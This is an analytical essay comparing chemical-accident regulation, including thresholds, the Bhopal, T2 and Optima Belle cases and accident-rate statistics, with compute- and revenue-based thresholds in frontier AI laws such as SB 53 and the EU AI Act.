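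Any threshold produces odd results close to the line, but a site with several chemicals, each just under its limit, is a more serious problem. The Seveso Directive deals with this by adding up each chemical's fraction of its threshold. A site with 8 tonnes of chlorine and 40 tonnes of ammonia is below both lower-tier thresholds, but 8/10 + 40/50 = 1.6, and any total of 1 or more puts the site in the lower tier. The American rules don't add up toxic chemicals this way, so a company could keep nine tenths of the threshold amount of each of a dozen toxic chemicals without falling under either rule.

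### The 2002 study of reactive chemicals

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board studied how often uncontrolled reactions cause accidents and whether regulators' lists cover the chemicals involved. It searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, journals, insurers' newsletters and news reports, for reactions that had caused injury, serious damage, pollution, or an order to evacuate or stay indoors. It found 167 in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people.

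| | Chemical covered | Not covered | Could not tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA's process safety standard | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| EPA's accident prevention rules | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Many of the accidents happened before OSHA's standard existed, so the table shows gaps in the lists, not what inspectors missed at the time. The 167 accidents are also only a sample, because no agency kept a complete record. The Board could check only whether a chemical was listed, not how much of it a site held. It therefore counted sites with a listed chemical below the threshold as covered, so the real gap was probably wider than the table suggests.

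The gap exists because a chemical's reactivity depends partly on what it comes into contact with. OSHA based its list of reactive chemicals on a 1975 rating system for firefighters, which measured how unstable each substance is by itself. In 1995, water got into a blender containing aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite at Napp Technologies in New Jersey, causing a fire and explosion that killed five workers. Neither ingredient was rated high enough to be on the list. Even if OSHA had added every chemical that the system rated as at least slightly unstable, the list would have covered less than half of the 167 accidents. The EPA listed no chemicals for reactivity because it could not find a property that identified the dangerous ones.

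More than 90% of the accidents involved hazards already described in published literature, but the companies running the reactions often had not checked it.

### T2 Laboratories and Optima Belle

T2 Laboratories had 12 employees and made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had started out blending solvents, and neither had worked with reactive processes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that they developed the process from old patents, which explain how to make a chemical but seldom describe what can go wrong.

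The chemist tested the recipe in a one-litre glass reactor, where it never got hotter than 380 °F (193 °C). The tests therefore stopped short of 390 °F (199 °C), above which sodium in the mixture reacts violently with the solvent. They also understated the need for cooling, because the glass reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling. A reactor produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its walls, and a larger reactor of the same shape has less wall for each litre. T2's production reactor held about 9,300 litres. If it had the same shape as the glass one, it had about a twenty-first as much wall per litre.

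Three of T2's first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly. The company kept changing the recipe without finding the cause, and later made its batches a third larger. On 19 December 2007 the cooling failed during batch 175 and the reactor exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

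T2's main problem was a lack of knowledge. The owner who died had returned to the plant to help and had told his staff he expected a fire. Money may also have been short, since T2 used parts of its cooling system until they broke. But a safety disc set to burst at 75 pounds per square inch instead of 400 would have cost very little and would probably have prevented the explosion. As for oversight, none of T2's chemicals was on either list, and OSHA found that the mixture did not meet its definition of a flammable liquid. The city's fire department had inspected the site but had practised for a sodium fire.

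A similar mistake had destroyed the Synthron plant in North Carolina the year before. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the plant's managers enlarged a recipe to fill a slightly bigger order than usual. The larger batch released heat more than twice as fast as the normal one, too fast for the cooling system to handle, and the explosion killed one worker.

In December 2020, a chemical dryer exploded at Belle, West Virginia, after safety information did not reach the people who needed it. Optima Belle, which processed chemicals for other companies, was drying a disinfectant ingredient for Clearon. Clearon had found Optima Belle through a broker. Clearon's data sheet gave a decomposition temperature of at least 240 °C, but Clearon had studies from the 1970s and 1980s showing that the danger began far below that. In a closed container, the chemical can start to decompose uncontrollably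 at about 81 °C. The companies skipped small-scale trials and put more than 8,000 pounds into a sealed dryer for the first batch. The explosion killed one worker, and people within two miles had to stay indoors for more than four hours.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) attributes the explosion partly to the chemical's absence from regulators' lists. Listing it might have prevented the explosion, but Optima Belle had already carried out a voluntary hazard analysis, which failed because it relied on the wrong temperature. A rule would have helped only if it had made the company check a second source. Lack of money does not seem to have been the problem, though Clearon was in a hurry because the pandemic had raised demand for disinfectants. OSHA fined Optima Belle $12,288 for an accident that did $33.1 million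 of damage to its property. A separate recommendation concerned Clearon's data sheet, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report* (2026) closed it in June 2026 as acceptably dealt with.

### Companies that officials knew about

On 21 March 2019 an explosion at the chemical company Tianjiayi, in Xiangshui county in eastern China, killed 78 people and severely injured 76. Xinhua's *Cause of deadly chemical plant blast in East China revealed* (2019) reports that the explosion began when chemical waste that the company had stored illegally for long periods caught fire by itself. Like T2's reactor, a large heap of waste that gives off heat has little surface, relative to its volume, for the heat to escape through.

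Regulators knew about Tianjiayi's safety violations and had punished it for them several times (Barrett, 2019), but it kept operating. The national safety regulator had also criticised the body that monitored the plant (Dialogue Earth's *China's latest chemical plant explosion was avoidable*). The official inquiry found that local authorities had failed to punish violations properly (China Daily's *Producers of chemicals to face inspection* (2019)). The company presumably saved money by keeping the waste, but it may still have been able to afford to dispose of it.

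The deadliest recent American case also involved a company that inspectors had visited. On 10 October 2025, workers at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee were melting explosives and pouring them into tubes when the building blew up, killing 16 people. Eggers (2026) reports in *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st century explosion* that state inspectors had found violations there in 2019 but had never gone back. OSHA's process safety standard applies to explosives makers, but federal regulators treat the industry as "low hazard" when they decide whom to inspect. The state later accused the company of "plain indifference" to safety and fined it about $3.1 million.

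Other operators hide their work from regulators. Caixin's *China Targets Deadly Underground Chemical Operations Amid Surge in Explosions* (2026) reports that untrained people in China began secretly making 2-nitro-3-methylbenzoic acid when its price rose sharply. Like MIC, it is a hazardous intermediate for an insecticide. One producer in Henan used another company's permits until an explosion killed three people in July 2025. Another, Jiapeng, had presented its project as a feed additive factory. The company was founded in June 2025, less than eight months before an explosion at its Shanxi plant killed eight people, according to Caixin's *Explosion at Newly Built Feed Plant Kills Eight in Shanxi* (2026). In 2024, a blast killed seven people in an abandoned factory where workers were illegally making a different chemical, Zhao (2024) reports in *Fatal blast caused by illegal production*.

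In April 2026 China added both chemicals to its list of hazardous substances, which subjects them to strict licensing. Licensing alone will not stop someone who claims to make animal feed. The authorities also plan to look for unusual purchases of ingredients, which seems more promising because even a hidden factory has to buy them.

### Should regulators concentrate on large sites?

The usual argument for thresholds is that large sites hold most of the hazard and that there are too few inspectors to visit every site, as was true in the state around Bhopal.

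Suppose 1,000 tonnes of an explosive chemical are split among ten large sites, and another 1,000 tonnes among 1,000 small ones. Inspectors who can make 50 visits a year could visit every large site five times a year, or every small one once in 20 years. The worst explosion at a large site would endanger about 21 times as much ground as the worst at a small one, so a government that mainly wants to prevent another Bhopal should inspect the large sites. But the small sites together endanger nearly five times as much ground as the large ones, so a government that wants to reduce total deaths has to do something about them too.

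Large operators can also be careless, which is a good reason to keep inspecting large sites. In May 2026 a tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, owned by a large Japanese paper company. The failure released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid and killed 11 workers. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) reports that a contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier. Managers at the mill asked for a new tank, but the parent company told them to cut other spending first, according to *Mass Casualty Explosions Bring Record Penalties* (Barab, 2026).

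Small firms may need a different kind of rule. T2's owners needed to be told that their reaction could run away, and inspection would have been an expensive way to tell them. At a hearing in 2002, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board raised the idea of requiring every chemical manufacturer, at a minimum, to identify its reactive hazards. The industry's trade groups had already opposed wider coverage, saying that it would cost a lot, achieve little and fall heavily on small businesses. That objection has force against the full 14-part programme, but it is much weaker against requiring a search of the published literature, which described the hazards involved in more than 90% of the accidents in the study.

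OSHA and the EPA did neither. The Board investigated 11 more accidents that happened between the study and the Belle explosion and involved chemicals neither rule covered. These accidents killed 28 people, 15 of them at West. Two of the others died at Bayer's plant at Institute, so the gap in the lists affected large firms too.

### Thresholds for AI

The main laws on frontier AI also set thresholds, based on the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Two of the laws also take revenue into account.

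| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the full duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations | No revenue test | Has applied since August 2025 |

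SB 53 has two tiers, like the Seveso Directive. Any developer above the computation threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only those with enough revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Engineers estimate training computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Training the same model on 9 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

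There is a good case that these thresholds catch the main danger. New and poorly understood abilities have mostly appeared first in the models trained with the most computation, which only a few companies can afford. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, so a regulator can act early. They would also find it harder to hide than Jiapeng did. With 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 116 days and uses enough electricity to be easily noticed. The thresholds also let students and small start-ups experiment without hiring a lawyer.

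One weakness of the thresholds is that the computation needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. If it fell by two thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched a little over two years later by one that took less than 10²⁵, which would be below all three thresholds. Developers can also use little computation to train a small model on the answers of a large one. Training computation shares a further weakness with OSHA's ratings, because it describes the model by itself, while what a model can do also depends on how long it runs, what software it can use and which systems it can reach.

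Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it, however many people use it. SB 53 reduces this problem by counting the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm can't avoid the fuller duties by putting its free models in a small subsidiary. An independent developer with little revenue could still be exempt from those duties.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, create a gap that a lower threshold would not close. The laws can require a developer to test and document a model before release, but afterwards thousands of people may have copies. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes only a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The EU's guidelines normally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation.

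On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. So small operators can do harm without training a model, and a threshold for developers will not identify them. But the attacks were familiar ones, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The report is therefore good evidence of a gap in oversight, but much weaker evidence that the gap already allows a catastrophe. Resold access is a separate problem, since it can involve models from companies well above every threshold.

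For now, thresholds seem a reasonable way to find the developers whose own accidents could be worst, but a poor way to control misuse. The Belle explosion suggests also requiring developers of any size to publish the results of safety tests with a model's weights. Anyone who adapts an open model depends on what its developer discloses, as Optima Belle depended on Clearon's data sheet. Publishing the results would add little expense if the developer had run the tests anyway.

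The thresholds will also need regular updates. OSHA never updated its list of chemicals in the list's first ten years, and the recommendation to cover more reactive hazards was still open in 2023. The AI laws make revision easier. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, though the legislature would have to act on its advice. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, and can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold because of what the model can do.

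## Have major chemical accidents become rarer?

In December 1984 the United States had no national process safety standard for chemical plants, no national law that let people find out what a nearby plant stored, and no agency devoted to investigating chemical accidents. It had all three by 1998. Accidents at regulated sites in Europe and the United States seem to have become less frequent since then, at least until the early 2020s. There has been only one disaster on the scale of Bhopal, so it is much harder to say whether another has become less likely.

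### New laws and agencies

Congress first responded by requiring companies to disclose information. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, companies have to report which hazardous chemicals they store, use and release, so that local people and fire departments can prepare. The National Research Council traces the act to both Bhopal and the 1985 leak at Institute.

Rules on how companies run their plants took longer. After Bhopal, OSHA began inspecting American plants that made or used MIC, and after the Institute leak it widened the inspections to other toxic chemicals. It had still not proposed a standard in 1989, when an accident at a Phillips 66 chemical plant killed 23 people. According to *Lessons Learned from 30 years of Process Safety Management* (2023), OSHA proposed one in July 1990, after an explosion at an Arco Chemical plant killed 17 more. A few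 months later Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require safety rules from both OSHA and the EPA. Congress also created the Chemical Safety Board, modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. OSHA's standard took effect in May 1992, the EPA issued its accident prevention rules in June 1996, and the Board started work in 1998.

India passed its Environment Protection Act in 1986 and amended its Factories Act in 1987. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* (Trushna and Tiwari, 2022) adds that environmental impact assessments became compulsory for large projects in 1994 and rules on emergency planning for chemical accidents followed in 1996.

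Europe already had the Seveso Directive, adopted in 1982 and named after an Italian town that a dioxin leak contaminated in 1976. The EU replaced it in 1996 and again in 2012. The 1996 version required governments to consider hazardous sites when deciding where people may build, which officials in Bhopal had failed to do. Thirty years after the disaster, an article in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal* (2014) still urged India to adopt this kind of planning.

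### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself. Canada's association of chemical producers started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and associations in the United States and many other countries adopted it. Members promise to follow codes on safety, pollution and relations with nearby communities.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the American programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They compared the toxic emissions that each plant has to report under the right-to-know law with the level expected for its size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox thought the programme was weak because it had no real penalties, so a company could join for the sake of its reputation and change very little.

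But routine emissions are a poor measure of safety from accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents at nearly 3,000 American plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. Both results could be right, because companies have more reason to prevent explosions, which destroy their own property, than routine pollution, which mostly harms other people. The accident estimate is less certain than it looks because companies chose whether to join, so the researchers had to separate the programme's effect statistically from other differences between members and non-members.

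### What each record counts

No worldwide register of chemical accidents exists, and national and regional registers count different things. A "denominator" here means the number of sites or amount of output that we compare the number of accidents with.

| Record | What counts | Who reports | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU's eMARS database | Accidents above set levels of harm, damage or quantity released | National governments | Sites under the Seveso Directive |
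| EPA's accident prevention programme | Accidents with a listed chemical that cause injury, serious damage or evacuation | Companies above the threshold | Registered sites |
| US Chemical Safety Board | Releases that cause death, serious injury or at least $1 million of damage | Companies of any size | None |
| Chinese official figures | Accidents graded mainly by deaths; "major" starts at ten | Companies, through local officials | None |
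| Indian official figures | "Significant" accidents | Several authorities | Major hazard sites |
| Insurers' lists | The largest property losses | Insurers and brokers | None |

A "major" accident can be far smaller than Bhopal. European Commission (2022) rules require governments to report any accident that meets the criteria in an annex to the Seveso Directive. One death meets the criteria, as does the release of 5% of a chemical's upper-tier threshold. For MIC, that is 7.5 kg, and the tank at Bhopal released several thousand times as much.

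### Europe and the United States

Governments reported 178 accidents to the European system in its first ten years, 1984 to 1993, or about 18 a year, according to CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS major accident reporting system*. Between 2000 and 2014 there were 421 major accidents, or about 28 a year, but by then many more countries belonged to the EU. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) calls the number relatively stable over those years, even though the number of sites increased. From 2019 to 2022 the average was under 22 a year at just over 11,000 sites, or about one a year for every 500 sites, and EU Reporter adds that the accidents did less damage.

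The recent fall is probably more than chance. At the earlier rate, those four years would have had about 112 accidents, give or take ten or so, but they had fewer than 88. Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 removed its sites from the figures, which may explain some of the difference.

EPA figures show a larger improvement in the United States. The agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports 147 accidents at 12,396 registered sites in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 sites in 2023. The rate fell by about 41%, from 1.19 to 0.70 accidents per 100 sites. Ammonia accidents in the food industry have also declined since the EPA issued its rules in 1996. Neither record includes a comparison group of similar sites without the rules, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline the rules caused.

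The Chemical Safety Board's figures, however, suggest that accidents have become more common. Painting & Coating Industry, a trade magazine, found 83 events in the Board's database for 2021 and 133 for 2025. Events with a death or serious injury rose from 60 to 91. Coming Clean's *Serious chemical accidents are rising in the U.S* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found 48 deaths in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. Yearly death tolls are a poor guide to a trend because one accident, like the explosion that killed 16 people in Tennessee, can change them greatly. The rise in events is harder to dismiss, since counts of this size normally vary by only about ten from year to year.

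But companies have had to report to the Board only since 2020, and some may not have known about the requirement in 2021. The pandemic also disrupted industry that year. These factors could explain part of the rise, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

In mid-2026 the EPA said that accidents had "unequivocally declined", while Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, said they were increasing. The two claims are compatible because the EPA counts accidents with listed chemicals at large enough sites between 2014 and 2023, while PEER counts a wider range of accidents between 2021 and 2025. PEER's lawyer Jeff Ruch made a good point in Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*, which is that the EPA lacks the data to credit companies' prevention plans for the decline. Most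 likely, registered sites did become safer up to 2023, and it is too early to tell whether the improvement has since reversed.

### China, India and the insurers

China's Ministry of Emergency Management counted 176 chemical accidents in 2018 and 164 in 2019, a fall of 7%. Deaths rose from 223 to 274, because the Tianjiayi explosion alone killed 78 people. The Chinese figures depend on local officials discovering and reporting accidents, which is doubtful for workshops that operate in secret.

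India's National Disaster Management Authority has reported more than 130 significant accidents in a decade, with 259 deaths, in a country with about 1,861 major hazard sites. This total shows that the laws passed after Bhopal left serious risks in place, though a single total can't show a trend. In May 2020, styrene, a liquid used to make plastics, overheated in a storage tank in Visakhapatnam, and its vapour killed at least 11 people. As at Bhopal, the liquid had reacted with itself in a tank that was too warm, and many neighbours were asleep.

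Insurers keep good records of expensive accidents because they pay for them. The broker Marsh publishes a list of the 100 largest losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, ranked by property damage after adjusting for inflation. This list is a poor measure of danger to the public. In 2019 explosions at a refinery in Philadelphia did about $750 million of damage without killing anyone, while the leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people and left most of the plant standing. As plants become larger and more valuable, recent accidents can also displace older ones on the list even if accidents are becoming rarer.

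### Did the danger move to other countries?

Accidents can become rarer in rich countries because plants there become safer or because dangerous work moves abroad. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Chemicals Outlook II* (2019) found that global chemical production capacity almost doubled between 2000 and 2017, with much of the growth in Asia. European and American accident records therefore cover a shrinking share of the industry.

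Even accident rates per site can mislead. If a country has 90 sites that each have a 0.2% chance of a major accident every year, and ten that each have a 5% chance, the average is 0.68%. If the ten dangerous sites close and identical ones open abroad, the country's average falls to 0.2%, a drop of about 70%, but no site has become safer and the expected number of accidents worldwide is the same.

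Some evidence suggests that hazardous industry grew abroad more than it relocated there. Castleman, who criticises multinational companies for exporting hazards, found that relatively few industries had moved abroad on a large scale to escape regulation. His examples of those that had are asbestos textiles, certain dyes and the recovery of arsenic from smelting. Most new plants in poorer countries served growing markets, as Bhopal's was supposed to. The number of sites under the Seveso Directive has also risen, so Europe did not simply lose its hazardous industry.

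People living near the new plants may be no safer. After Bhopal, large chemical companies announced that they applied the same standards everywhere. Castleman points out that much of the work is now done by separate suppliers and contractors, who are not bound by that promise. In the 2014 issue of Loss Prevention Bulletin, David Edwards also warned that companies were building larger plants in places less able to handle an accident, and urged them to export inherently safer designs instead.

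### Why small accidents are a poor guide to large ones

Suppose an industry has 100 ordinary accidents a year, each of which kills one person, and a one-in-40 chance each year of a disaster that kills 4,000. Over the long run, ordinary accidents and disasters each kill an average of 100 people a year. If better maintenance halves the number of ordinary accidents but doesn't change the chance of a disaster, there is about a 78% chance that the next ten years will include no disaster. In that case, the records will show that deaths have halved, even though the long-run average has fallen by only a quarter.

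Ordinary accidents are a better guide to disasters when the two have the same causes, as they sometimes do. The leaking valves and missing slip blinds at Bhopal caused small leaks for years, and a manager who had taken those leaks seriously might have prevented the large one. In other cases the causes are different. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel concluded that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence of good process safety. Handrails and safety boots prevent many injuries, but they could not have prevented this explosion, which happened after a tower was overfilled with petrol ingredients.

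Regulators have trouble measuring a rule's effect even on ordinary accidents. New Jersey has long required some chemical companies to consider inherently safer designs. In 2019 the EPA noted that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national average, and used this to justify dropping a similar national rule. When it looked again in 2022, it found that the relevant industries in New Jersey had between zero and two accidents a year, too few to show whether the rule worked.

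### What can 42 years without another Bhopal show?

No chemical accident since December 1984 has killed thousands of people within a few days. Suppose that such disasters happen at random, at a constant average rate of r a year worldwide. The chance of having none in 42 years is

P(none) = e^(−42r)

The chance of 42 years without a disaster is 5% when r = ln(20) / 42, or about 7% a year, and it is smaller at higher rates. We can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one disaster every 14 years, but not a rate of one every 20 years. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a disaster.

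Starting the count the day after Bhopal also makes the industry's record look better than it is, because it leaves out Bhopal itself, the one such disaster that happened. Counting from 1945 to 2026 gives one in about 81 years. The same kind of calculation shows that this is consistent with an average rate anywhere from one every 17 years to one every 1,600 years, with a 5% chance of error at each end.

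The lack of another such disaster since 1984 is still some evidence of improvement. If the rate had stayed at one every 40 years, the chance of none since then would be about 35%. If safety measures had made disasters ten times as rare, it would be about 90%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely in 1984 should now put the probability of improvement at about 72%, a modest change after 42 years. If the industry has grown much in that time, even a constant worldwide rate would mean that plants had become safer on average.

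Physical changes are stronger evidence, because nobody has to wait for a disaster to observe them. The Institute plant no longer stores MIC, so it cannot release 115 tonnes of the chemical. By this measure, progress has been uneven. About 50 American refineries still use hydrogen fluoride, which is corrosive and highly toxic. In tests that the physicist Ronald Koopman ran for an oil company in the 1980s, 1,000 gallons of it formed a cloud that stayed close to the ground and could have travelled for miles. The 2019 explosions at a Philadelphia refinery released more than 5,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride, and the Chemical Safety Board credited the wind with sparing the neighbourhood.

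### American rules in late 2026

The US EPA tightened its accident prevention rules in January 2017, reversed most of the new requirements in 2019 and tightened the rules again in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of the 2024 version. Reilly (2026), in *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*, calls these changes a "regulatory tug-of-war". The main 2024 requirements do not apply until May 2027, so companies may never have to follow them.

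The 2024 rules require oil refineries and chemical manufacturers to look for safer technologies. Those with a recent accident, those close to another such plant, and refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in a process called alkylation must also adopt at least one practical safeguard. The proposal would drop the requirement to adopt a safeguard and limit the search for safer technologies to new processes. It would also require an independent audit only after two accidents in five years, rather than after one. The EPA estimates that companies would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's main trade association, welcomed the proposal and pointed to Responsible Care as proof of its members' commitment. In mid-2026, the EPA expected to finish the rule late that year.

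The EPA argues that accidents were already falling before the 2024 rules, so most sites must have had good prevention programmes. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) replies that figures from before the rules took effect cannot show whether the rules are needed, and that 335 accidents between 2014 and 2023 affected people or property outside the site. The EPA's argument is somewhat persuasive for ordinary accidents, because $240 million a year is a lot to spend on an unproven benefit. It is much weaker for hydrogen fluoride, because a fall in small accidents is very little evidence about the risk of a toxic cloud over a city, which the requirement to consider alternatives was meant to address.

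The EPA has already delayed a separate new rule that requires sites near water to plan for spills of hazardous substances. Carter (2026), in *EPA Spill Rule*, reports that in October 2026 the agency gave these sites three more years, until June 2030, to comply.

The White House has also tried repeatedly to close the Chemical Safety Board. In January 2026 the House voted 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15 for a bill that gave the Board $14 million to operate until the end of September, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The President's budget for 2027 again proposes no money for the Board, according to the Board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. In April a leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant in West Virginia's Kanawha County killed two workers, and the Board sent investigators.

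The administration says that the Board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. But those agencies enforce rules, and the Board's most useful findings have included gaps in the rules themselves, as in its 2002 study of reactive chemicals. An agency is less likely to look for faults in its own rules. A spokeswoman for the Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers and distributors, told The Spokesman-Review that it was "deeply concerned" about the proposal. The Board reported in its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) that it had issued 22 investigation reports and 161 recommendations in three years.

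The Chemical Safety Board's weakness is that it can only make recommendations. In November 2026 it repeated a warning about the lack of equipment for shutting off leaks from a safe distance, which it had linked to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

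### What did adaptation cost?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to adapt to AI partly because they think small failures will come before large ones and give regulators something to act on. The chemical industry's record is better evidence that small failures come first than that regulators will act on them. The Bhopal plant had years of small failures, including a death, but the authorities acted only after thousands of people had died.

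Even then, regulators were slow. OSHA's standard took effect seven and a half years after Bhopal, and the EPA's rules came four years after that. The accidents at Phillips and Arco killed 40 people while OSHA was still working on its proposal. A standard might not have saved them, but it was meant to prevent accidents of that kind. OSHA did not start its first programme of process safety inspections at ammonia refrigeration plants until 2002. It found that the inspections took a lot of staff time, and made a shorter version permanent in 2011. Two years later, 15 people died at West because of a chemical that was still missing from both the OSHA and EPA lists.

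The view that institutions adapt is therefore only partly right about chemicals. Governments and companies learned a lot, and many people are probably alive because of it. But the learning took decades, followed deaths more often than warnings, and helped rich countries more than the country that had suffered most. The current proposals in Washington also show that a government can withdraw a protection because accidents have become less common, even though earlier protections may partly explain the decline.

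California and the European Union had rules for frontier AI developers in force before any AI accident on the scale of Bhopal, so in that respect legislators have moved faster on AI than they did on chemicals. It will be difficult to tell whether those rules work. Even if no disaster happens in their first ten years, the formula that gives 7% a year for chemicals would rule out only disaster rates above about 30% a year.

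## How far can the harm spread?

The Bhopal gas leak, the deadliest chemical accident in history, did most of its damage within one city. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that the gas spread over a radius of about 7 km and exposed more than half a million people. An AI system connected to the internet can affect an organisation on another continent as easily as one next door. Harm that spreads further isn't necessarily more severe for each person or organisation affected.

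### Why a gas cloud fades

A tank can release only a limited amount of gas, and the wind dilutes it as it spreads. Some of the gas also reacts on the way or ends up on the ground, on plants and in ponds.

Mixing with air probably did the most to limit the reach of the gas at Bhopal. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* (Shusterman and Salmon, 2025) explains that methyl isocyanate (MIC) reacts slowly with moisture in the air, so people breathed mainly MIC itself. It reacts quickly with liquid water, including the thin layer on the eyes and in the lungs.

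A simple formula gives the concentration at a given distance. If a source releases Q kilograms of gas a second into a wind of speed u, and the cloud has grown to a width w and a height h, the concentration is

C = Q / (u × w × h)

If 29 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC) escaped at Bhopal over two hours, the release rate was about 4 kg a second. Suppose the wind blew at 2 metres a second, and the cloud was 300 metres wide and 50 metres tall after 1 km. Each cubic metre of air in the cloud would then hold about 133 mg of MIC, or 56 parts per million (ppm). If the cloud keeps growing wider and taller in proportion to the distance, the concentration falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles. If a layer of warm air stops the cloud growing taller, the concentration halves with each doubling.

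| Distance from the plant | Cloud grows wider and taller | Cloud grows only wider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | 56 ppm | 56 ppm |
| 2 km | 14 ppm | 28 ppm |
| 4 km | 3.5 ppm | 14 ppm |
| 7 km | 1.1 ppm | 8 ppm |

Shusterman and Salmon give estimates from a more detailed model that used the weather on the night: above 25 ppm in the worst-hit areas, 8 to 19 ppm in "badly affected" ones, 1.5 to 4 ppm in "moderately affected" ones, and below 1 ppm in "mildly affected" ones. The middle column comes close to this range, but partly by luck, since the starting size of the cloud is a guess. With the larger release they report, 40 tons in 90 minutes, every figure would be about two thirds higher. A layer of warm air also lay over Bhopal that night, so the real cloud may have thinned out more slowly than the middle column suggests.

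Survival depended on the concentration of methyl isocyanate (MIC) people breathed. In American experiments, rats and mice that breathed 20 or 30 ppm for two hours began to die within 15 to 18 hours, and more died eight to ten days later. At about 1 ppm, MIC mainly irritates the eyes and airways. Within the 7 km radius, most of the deaths were close to the plant and downwind of it, among people whose doors and windows did not seal.

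The size of the tank also limited the area the gas could affect at once. Irritation starts at roughly 1.3 ppm. Spread evenly at that concentration, 29 tonnes of MIC would fill about 9.4 cubic kilometres of air. In a layer 50 metres deep, that would cover 188 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 7.7 km. Whatever the wind, the gas could not have irritated everyone in a much larger area at the same moment.

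### Rivers and groundwater

A river carries pollution much further than the wind does, because its banks stop the pollution from spreading sideways. In November 1986 a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel, Switzerland. The water firefighters sprayed on it washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. The pollution killed fish for hundreds of kilometres and reached France, Germany and the Netherlands, whose governments had no authority over the warehouse.

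Dilution can make a chemical more dangerous. In July 1991 a train derailed on a bridge over the Sacramento River in California and spilled 19,500 gallons of metam sodium, a soil pesticide. American transport officials had not classed it as hazardous, because the concentrated liquid does little direct harm to living tissue. But in water it breaks down into methyl isothiocyanate, a close relative of MIC. The river gave off this vapour for days as the spill moved towards Lake Shasta, 40 miles downstream. Shusterman and Salmon report that 705 people complained of symptoms and seven went into hospital. The spill also killed hundreds of thousands of trout.

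Groundwater moves slowly, but pollution can stay in it for decades. McCord and colleagues connect contaminated groundwater at Bhopal with MIC. MIC is very unlikely to be in the wells today, because it reacts quickly with liquid water. A more likely source is the waste that the plant left on its land, in which case the wells would have become polluted even if no gas had escaped.

### People exposed before birth

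McCord and colleagues looked for lasting harm in people who were in the womb during the Bhopal disaster. They used data on Madhya Pradesh residents from two Indian household surveys, covering 13,369 men in 1999 and 7,031 men and 40,786 women in 2015–16.

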